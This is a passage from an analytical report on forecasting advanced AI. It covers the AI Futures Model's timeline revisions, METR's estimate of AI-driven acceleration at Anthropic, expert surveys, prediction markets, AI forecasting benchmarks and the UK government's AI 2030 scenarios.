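Lifland accepted several errors and corrected the model, but he defended the general idea of a superexponential curve. An AI that can do any task a person can do, however long, has an infinite horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, the curve has to bend upwards at some point. Going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. These are fair reasons to expect a bend, but they don't show when it will come or how sharp it will be. Lifland also thought that people who have to plan around AI are better off with a rough explicit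 model than with none.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues recalled that the model's date for the superhuman coder had been December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030 because he had added time for whatever the model might be missing. In August he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, but by November he expected AI to replace entire research teams in 2027, which would make both dates too late. titotal was right that the reasoning for an early date was weak, but that weakness was not evidence for a late date.

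### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model, which combines Davidson's feedback loop with measured abilities. It follows one leading company, which runs experiments using computing power and coding labour from human programmers and AI agents. How much the company learns from them depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions. The lessons improve the algorithms and so raise effective compute, which makes the AI better at coding and eventually gives it better research taste.

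The model has two main stages before any intelligence explosion. AI first automates coding, then research taste. The model originally used METR's time horizon only to set the threshold for the Automated Coder. Each author enters their own ranges and then adjusts the output by judgment.

The new model put full coding automation about three years later than the old one, mainly because its authors now expected AI to help less before it could do all the coding. Progress in 2025 had also been slower than some forecasters expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August of that year, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate. Between January and August 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence moved from 2027 to the end of 2029.

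Three months after the new forecasting model came out, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New AI models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the time horizon he required, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement showed that one year was the right requirement. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so under simple exponential growth this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

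Lifland and colleagues agreed that this was a serious weakness. In August they wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up its programmers, and gave most weight to the speed-up. The speed-up measure also avoids part of Naam's objection to forecasts built on METR's chart, because it is supposed to describe real work inside a company.

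### A model with three parameters

The August projection that put the Automated Coder 21 months away comes from a simplified version of the model, which anyone can check by hand. If the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus 1, grows exponentially, the time to reach the milestone is:

T = d × log₂((m − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's speed-up, m is the speed-up corresponding to an Automated Coder, and d is the time the gain takes to double. With Kokotajlo's estimates of 2x, 20x and five months, T is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months.

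Each of the three inputs is uncertain. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x for today's speed-up falls between the two sources he had. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4x.

In the same surveys, staff estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. This suggests that the gain above 1x grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of that jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for it lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

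Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced open-source programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. But a constant exaggeration distorts the doubling time less than the starting point. If staff always report triple the true gain, the reported gain still grows 12-fold. The estimated doubling time is too short only if the exaggeration grows over time.

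The table shows how far the date moves with different inputs, keeping the milestone at 20x and starting in mid-August 2026.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 3.6 months | Gain doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x (top of the range in METR's study) | 24 months: August 2028 | 33 months: May 2029 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 15 months: November 2027 | 21 months: May 2028 |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff survey) | 10 months: June 2027 | 13 months: September 2027 |

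The dates span almost two years, although every input in the table has some evidence behind it. The choice of milestone matters less than the doubling time, since an error in the doubling time stretches or shrinks the entire interval. The full AI Futures Model puts the Automated Coder at 32x in the median case, and using that figure with Kokotajlo's other estimates adds only three and a half months.

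The full model also lets the doubling time fall as AI takes over more tasks. Kokotajlo found that its three ways of setting the threshold (time horizon, revenue and speed-up) all gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is only weak evidence, because he had chosen the parameters for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters.

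### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

A METR study of Anthropic soon provided a test of the model. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

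The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

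Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR named other weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. However, the estimate includes unreleased models, which outsiders cannot see. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7x without them.

It is even harder to say how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic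 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreements within METR's team. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

More computing power for experiments is one possible cause of the acceleration besides AI. Researchers test ideas in small runs before using them in a large one, and a company can expand its capacity for these tests without speeding up the growth of its main training runs. Tadepalli (2026) considers this a likely cause in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings in a published explainer, but later grew less comfortable with that position.

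### From METR's report to a date

The AI Futures Project turned METR's two estimates into one input for its model. If several causes multiply to double the pace of progress, and AI accounts for 80% of the effect, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). If the causes add instead, the figure is 1.8. Making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips, and higher productivity doesn't give employees more of them.

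The group then kept only the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. This standard way of updating a simulation discards runs that contradict the new evidence, so the remaining runs show what the model implies if that evidence is right. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods. The table gives some of their dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

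| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much speed-up each extra index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

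The dates cluster because the methods share evidence. Nearly all of them depend on data about one company, and several depend directly on METR's estimate. The February date is also less reliable than it looks. Fewer than 4% of even Kokotajlo's August runs had reached 1.7x, so the remaining runs are those in which several uncertain numbers happened to be extreme at once. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the date moved later, because AI's contribution had to grow less abruptly than in most of those runs.

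Filtering cannot fix a model with the wrong structure. The group looked for the fault in both the parameters and the equations but reached no strong conclusions.

### Good updating or a fragile model?

The table below shows how the forecasts by the two authors with the longest record changed. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, so the last two rows can be compared only with each other.

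| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Around 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Good forecasting can require large revisions. Under the AI Futures Model, a 1.7x speed-up by November had a 4% chance. Suppose that in August someone was 90% sure the model was sound and gave a 10% chance to a faster alternative, under which the speed-up was 40% likely. Once the speed-up happens, they should consider the alternative slightly more likely than the model, because 0.10 × 0.40 is 0.040 and 0.90 × 0.04 is 0.036.

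Changes in a good forecast should also be unpredictable. A forecaster who expects to name an earlier date in three months should name it now. Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, so there is no constant drift. All three 2026 revisions went the same way, but that would happen a quarter of the time even if each revision were equally likely to go either way.

Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that many people should have changed their views sooner, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months. The April update had noted that some researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research earlier than the update forecast, but gave their views little weight. Other careful observers had not expected much acceleration either. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making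 researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

The August adjustments for unknown errors went in the wrong direction if METR is right. Lifland moved the model's forecast later to allow for limitations it might have left out, though by less than in 2025 because the new model was better tested. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%. Both treated unknown errors mainly as a reason to expect a later date. A missing factor can just as easily make the date earlier, so the adjustments should have put more probability on early dates as well as late ones.

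The argument that the model is fragile rests on the uncertainty of its new input, a 1.7x speed-up that nobody observed. At 1.3x, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so a result that low would not have been surprising. At the high end, 3x, AI's contribution would be about 2.4x. The same report can therefore support either barely changing the August forecast or moving it even earlier than the group did. Mowshowitz concluded in *AI #194*, written in the week after the report, that there had been "too much updating", only part of which made up for earlier delay.

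The step from automated research to TED-AI adds a separate uncertainty. Tadepalli notes that METR studied only progress towards automating AI research. An AI that is superhuman at that work may still need data from medicine, law or management that it cannot produce by reasoning alone. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often cite this, and METR's report contains no evidence against their argument. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a further milestone on the same path, so evidence for faster AI research automatically moves its forecast for TED-AI earlier.

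The November revision is therefore easier to defend for the Superhuman AI Researcher than for TED-AI. For both, the evidence supports the direction of the revision better than its size. A ministry or investor using the model should ask for its dates for AI contributions of 1.2x and 2.4x as well as 1.7x, and check whether the plan still works under all three.

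## Asking people, markets and AI systems for probabilities

Every trend line and causal model depends on someone's judgment about which trend to extend or which inputs to believe. Forecasters can also ask for that judgment directly, by surveying researchers, rewarding people for accuracy and running markets in which people bet on events. Since 2024 they have also asked AI systems the same questions.

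### Surveys and panels

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake.

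Each respondent pairs three years with probabilities, such as 10% by 2032, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, then combines the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment calls. The headline forecast is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

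The headline forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the first survey, then about 2060, 2047 and 2042 in later rounds. The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight of those years are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 to changed answers. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098, so there is still a puzzling gap of 56 years between the two wordings.

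The choice between mean and median also affects the result. The 2024 respondents gave a mean probability of 18% and a median of 10% that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About a quarter of them answered 25% or more, which raises the mean but not the median.

A low response rate is a problem only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that they do, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may never open the survey. In response, AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median risk estimate as everyone else.

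That is a good defence of the risk figures, but a weaker one of the dates. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than other respondents. Staff at the leading AI companies, who can see unreleased models, are probably under-represented too, because their employers now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

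The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same people: 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. When it repeats a question, a shift in the median shows that people have changed their minds, whereas AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median shows neither. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize) by 2040, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and a quarter said 30% or less.

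### Tournaments, crowds and markets

Unlike surveys, forecasting tournaments reward participants for accuracy. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. They went through four stages of deliberation, and the organisers also rewarded written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

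On crowd platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the event is 40% likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Such purchases push the price up, so the price works as a rough probability.

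Market prices are less reliable for distant events. At 4% interest, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so the price will be too low unless the market pays interest on traders' money. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that traders also profit from contracts whose exact wording differs from their obvious meaning. A price can therefore reflect the wording more than the event people care about.

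All these methods pool many opinions, and the algebra of the Brier score shows why that helps:

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here pᵢ is each person's probability, p̄ is their mean and o is the outcome. The pooled forecast's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of opinion. Suppose three people give an event chances of 10%, 20% and 60%, and it happens. Their average squared error is 0.54 and the spread is 0.05, so the pooled forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49. Pooling reduces the error more when people disagree more, but it cannot remove an error they all share. If everyone in the group underestimates the pace of progress, the average will too.

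### Questions nobody can settle

A tournament can reward accuracy only if someone eventually learns the answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that forecasters of extreme risks get feedback slowly and that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Organisers have tried several workarounds, all of which change what the forecasters' probabilities mean.

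One way to settle whether AGI has arrived is to appoint a judge. The XPT included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Each figure combines the chance that AGI arrives with the chance that Bostrom agrees it has.

LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what share of its panelists would choose each description as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The two are different because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" can give that answer while thinking rapid progress very unlikely.

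Strict criteria for resolving a question avoid disputes but can measure something other than what planners want to know. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters' median date was December 2035. Three months later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the problem concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Metaculus question can't resolve until a journal publishes a proof, so its forecasters also had to predict when that would happen.

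A company can also stop using the measure that a forecast depends on. A survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 asked people whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could be used to persuade people. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers.

### How the forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to the AI outcomes that occurred.

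| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports a similar, earlier miss in commissioned forecasts on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The first year's results landed in the far upper tail of what forecasters thought possible. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, however, Open Philanthropy found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

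Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 XPT questions, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But taken individually, neither group's forecasts beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but not trend extrapolation.

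The experts may have done better on AI because they tend to expect fast progress in their own field, not because they know more about it. That tendency would help their score when the field moves fast. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters did. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

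A survey by the website AI Digest produced much better benchmark forecasts. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior and unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The starting scores in the table include those of OpenAI's o3 model, whose results appeared around the time of the survey.

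| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
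| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technological advances the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they thought the test was hard and did not extend the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would reveal dangerous abilities. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, partly because people expected scores to keep climbing steeply until they approached the maximum.

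The revenue forecast was too low because the survey's starting figure was out of date and because forecasters underestimated growth. The starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on data from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to the December figure, but revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

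Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Most of the error came from the weapons forecast, which was low because many respondents doubted that AI would give meaningful help to people without expert training.

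LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 look slow by comparison. AI passed Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro a year early, even though Todd was more optimistic about both tests than most of the panel. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the same date, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

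The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, 28 years earlier. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 estimate as 27 years away, or 2050, so the expected date became about four years later between surveys, while the date for high-level machine intelligence became five years earlier. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and the critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

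Forecasters have done better on the economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. They deserve limited credit, because simply assuming no change would have produced the same forecast. Their forecasts of future growth will be a harder test. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study in which economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public estimated growth under different speeds of AI progress. With moderate progress, they expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual GDP growth over the next five years. Even with rapid progress, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year.

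Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts about right overall.

### Which group forecast best?

Todd ranks the groups by how accurate their forecasts were over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen months to arrive.

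A different selection of predictions gives the leaders a much worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows the loudest public claims about AI, mostly from prominent figures in the field. Of the five claims it had settled by September 2026, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five claims are a very small sample, and the site counts predictions that come true late as failures, while Todd's rule does not. But Todd already knew the results when choosing which statements to compare, and leaders make so many loosely worded predictions that it is easy to find support for either a good or a bad record.

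Todd's questions are also closely related. A single burst of progress raises scores in mathematics and programming and probably revenue too, so ten correct answers may reflect one good guess about the overall pace. Statisticians estimate the number of independent observations in such a set as:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between outcomes. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones.

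When progress is fast, the people who predicted the fastest progress look like the best forecasters. A slowdown would have reversed Todd's ranking, even with no change in anyone's forecasting skill. The AI Digest survey offers a small check on this because its respondents held different views about the long run. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks no better than those who expected it later.

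The ranking gives planners a reason not to dismiss a forecast of fast AI progress merely because superforecasters disagree with it, but it cannot settle whom to believe about AGI's arrival or dangers. In the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with participants' views of long-term risk, so the people with the best scores did not favour any one side.

### AI systems as forecasters

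An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that makes it search for evidence, break the question into parts and combine several attempts. The Forecasting Research Institute compares such systems with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions about future events. Half come from prediction markets and crowd platforms, and ForecastBench automatically generates the other half from data such as share prices and records of armed conflict.

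The comparison with humans is indirect because the Institute collected forecasts from 39 superforecasters once, in July 2024, and AI systems have answered different questions since. To adjust for differences in question difficulty, the Institute subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's score on the market questions. On the 57 of those questions that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, so the superforecasters were better by 0.017.

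In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The test gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 41% of the time if the two were equally good. This does not prove that they are equal. The system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, but the Institute says its evidence supports parity better than an AI lead.

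AI matched the human score sooner than most people expected. LEAP's median superforecaster thought AI would beat it in 2028, the median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. Unusually, the superforecasters expected the fastest progress. A trend line was more accurate than any of these three forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had measured an improvement of about 0.016 Brier points a year and put parity about a year away.

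Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had already explained why an early AI win would mean less than it seemed. The human scores date from 2024, many questions reward quick access to data more than judgment, and with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually win by luck. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but LEAP's panelists raised the same concerns.

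The most serious objection is that the models copy market prices. Entrants usually see the price from ten days before the forecast is due, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 423,396 forecasts to find out how much the entrants added. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date. That comparison is a little harsh, because no entrant had seen that price. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard also did no better than a forecaster who repeated the older price.

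The Institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9. So the objection holds for most models, which rely on the price but are less accurate than the price itself. It is weaker against Cassi's system, which beat the market by 0.022, slightly more than the superforecasters did. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some mentioned it in their reasons. Neither lead over the market remains significant after correcting for testing 527 entries at once, although other people had singled out both entrants before Dominus ran the test.

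Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by giving bots and professional forecasters the same new questions and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. For a yes-or-no event that happens, the score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots averaged a score of −20, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than professional forecasters did. By spring 2026 the average was −1.25, or about 1% lower. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Wilson's (2026) report for Metaculus, found that the professionals still led that spring and that humans took nine of the top ten individual places. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the summer average at −0.26. The professionals' lead in both seasons could easily have been due to chance, though humans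 still took the top four individual places in the summer.

Metaculus also found that pooling every bot's forecasts worked poorly. A team of all 274 bots scored −12 in the summer, far worse than the ten best, because the many weak forecasters outweighed the good ones.

AI won outright in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup. In July, Metaculus users put a bot's chance of winning the summer event at 15%. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September bots finished first, second and fifth. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part.

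These live contests are more trustworthy than tests on past events, because the answers to past questions may have leaked into a model's training data or search results. In May, before the ForecastBench result, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) noted that most claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters relied on tests of past events, and that nobody had reliably reproduced those results on large sets of new questions.

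AI forecasters let more people get a good forecast, even without beating the best humans. When Astral Codex Ten asked one system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, it produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, for $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. A team of superforecasters would charge thousands of dollars and need weeks. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that a model can do a week of human research in half an hour. The same forecaster finds that models are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

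There is much less evidence on forecasts of long-range or unprecedented events. Two systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Scott Alexander, who runs Astral Codex Ten and hopes for such a treaty, was not persuaded, because he thought the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. He may be right, but this is also a convenient reason to reject an unwelcome number, and there is no track record to check it against.

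Planners often need a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a major cyberattack if the government restricts a certain kind of model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts think the systems have improved since, but still rank them below the best humans. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead planners if they read it as the effect of a policy. If governments tend to restrict models when they fear an attack, the forecast will be higher with the restriction than without it, even if restrictions don't cause attacks.

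## Building scenarios of advanced AI, and whether scenarios improve decisions

A conditional forecast answers one what-if question with a number, whereas a scenario describes the whole situation. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists several standards for scenarios. Each one has to be internally consistent, plausible, relevant to the decision and a challenge to what the organisation expects, and the scenarios in a set have to differ in more than degree. "Plausible" means only that the events could happen, so a set can meet all these standards and still omit the most likely future.

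### How the British government built its scenarios

The British government wrote its first AI scenarios in a hurry. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) began as material for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 (GO-Science is short for the Government Office for Science), and the officials warn that they may have missed some evidence and perspectives. They consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government, and worked in five steps:

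1. They chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly for the future of AI and are hard to predict: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; the level and distribution of use; and geopolitics.
2. For each factor they described two plausible extremes for 2030. Two options for each of five factors give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
3. They compared every extreme with every other and discarded combinations that could not sensibly occur together. This left 13.
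4. The experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.
5. The officials wrote a full narrative for each of the five.

The third step, morphological analysis, asks a planner to judge whether pairs of outcomes can coexist, instead of judging whole combinations at once. With five factors and two extremes for each, there are 40 pairs of outcomes from different factors. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 possible combinations, since the other three factors can still take either value.

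A mistaken ruling therefore excludes many possible futures at once. In the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will lead to wider use. It adds that adoption could be low even if AI is very capable, because access is restricted or because laws, culture and organisational habits discourage use. None of its five scenarios describes that world, although Britain in 2026 already shows signs of it. Only about one firm in four uses AI, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms do.

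The officials who wrote the first edition also left out any largely favourable future, because they wanted to show what could happen without government action, and most of their experts thought such action was needed to avoid the risks. In June 2026 their successors added a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", in which AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people stay involved in most decisions and the economy booms.

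The new edition keeps the original uncertainties with small changes. Job losses are now a factor of their own, because the officials did not want to confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to employment. Constraints such as computing power have moved from ownership to capability. Each scenario also has a score from 1 to 5 on every factor. An annex matches the new scenarios to the old ones:

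| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption from 2 to 1, access from 1 to 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
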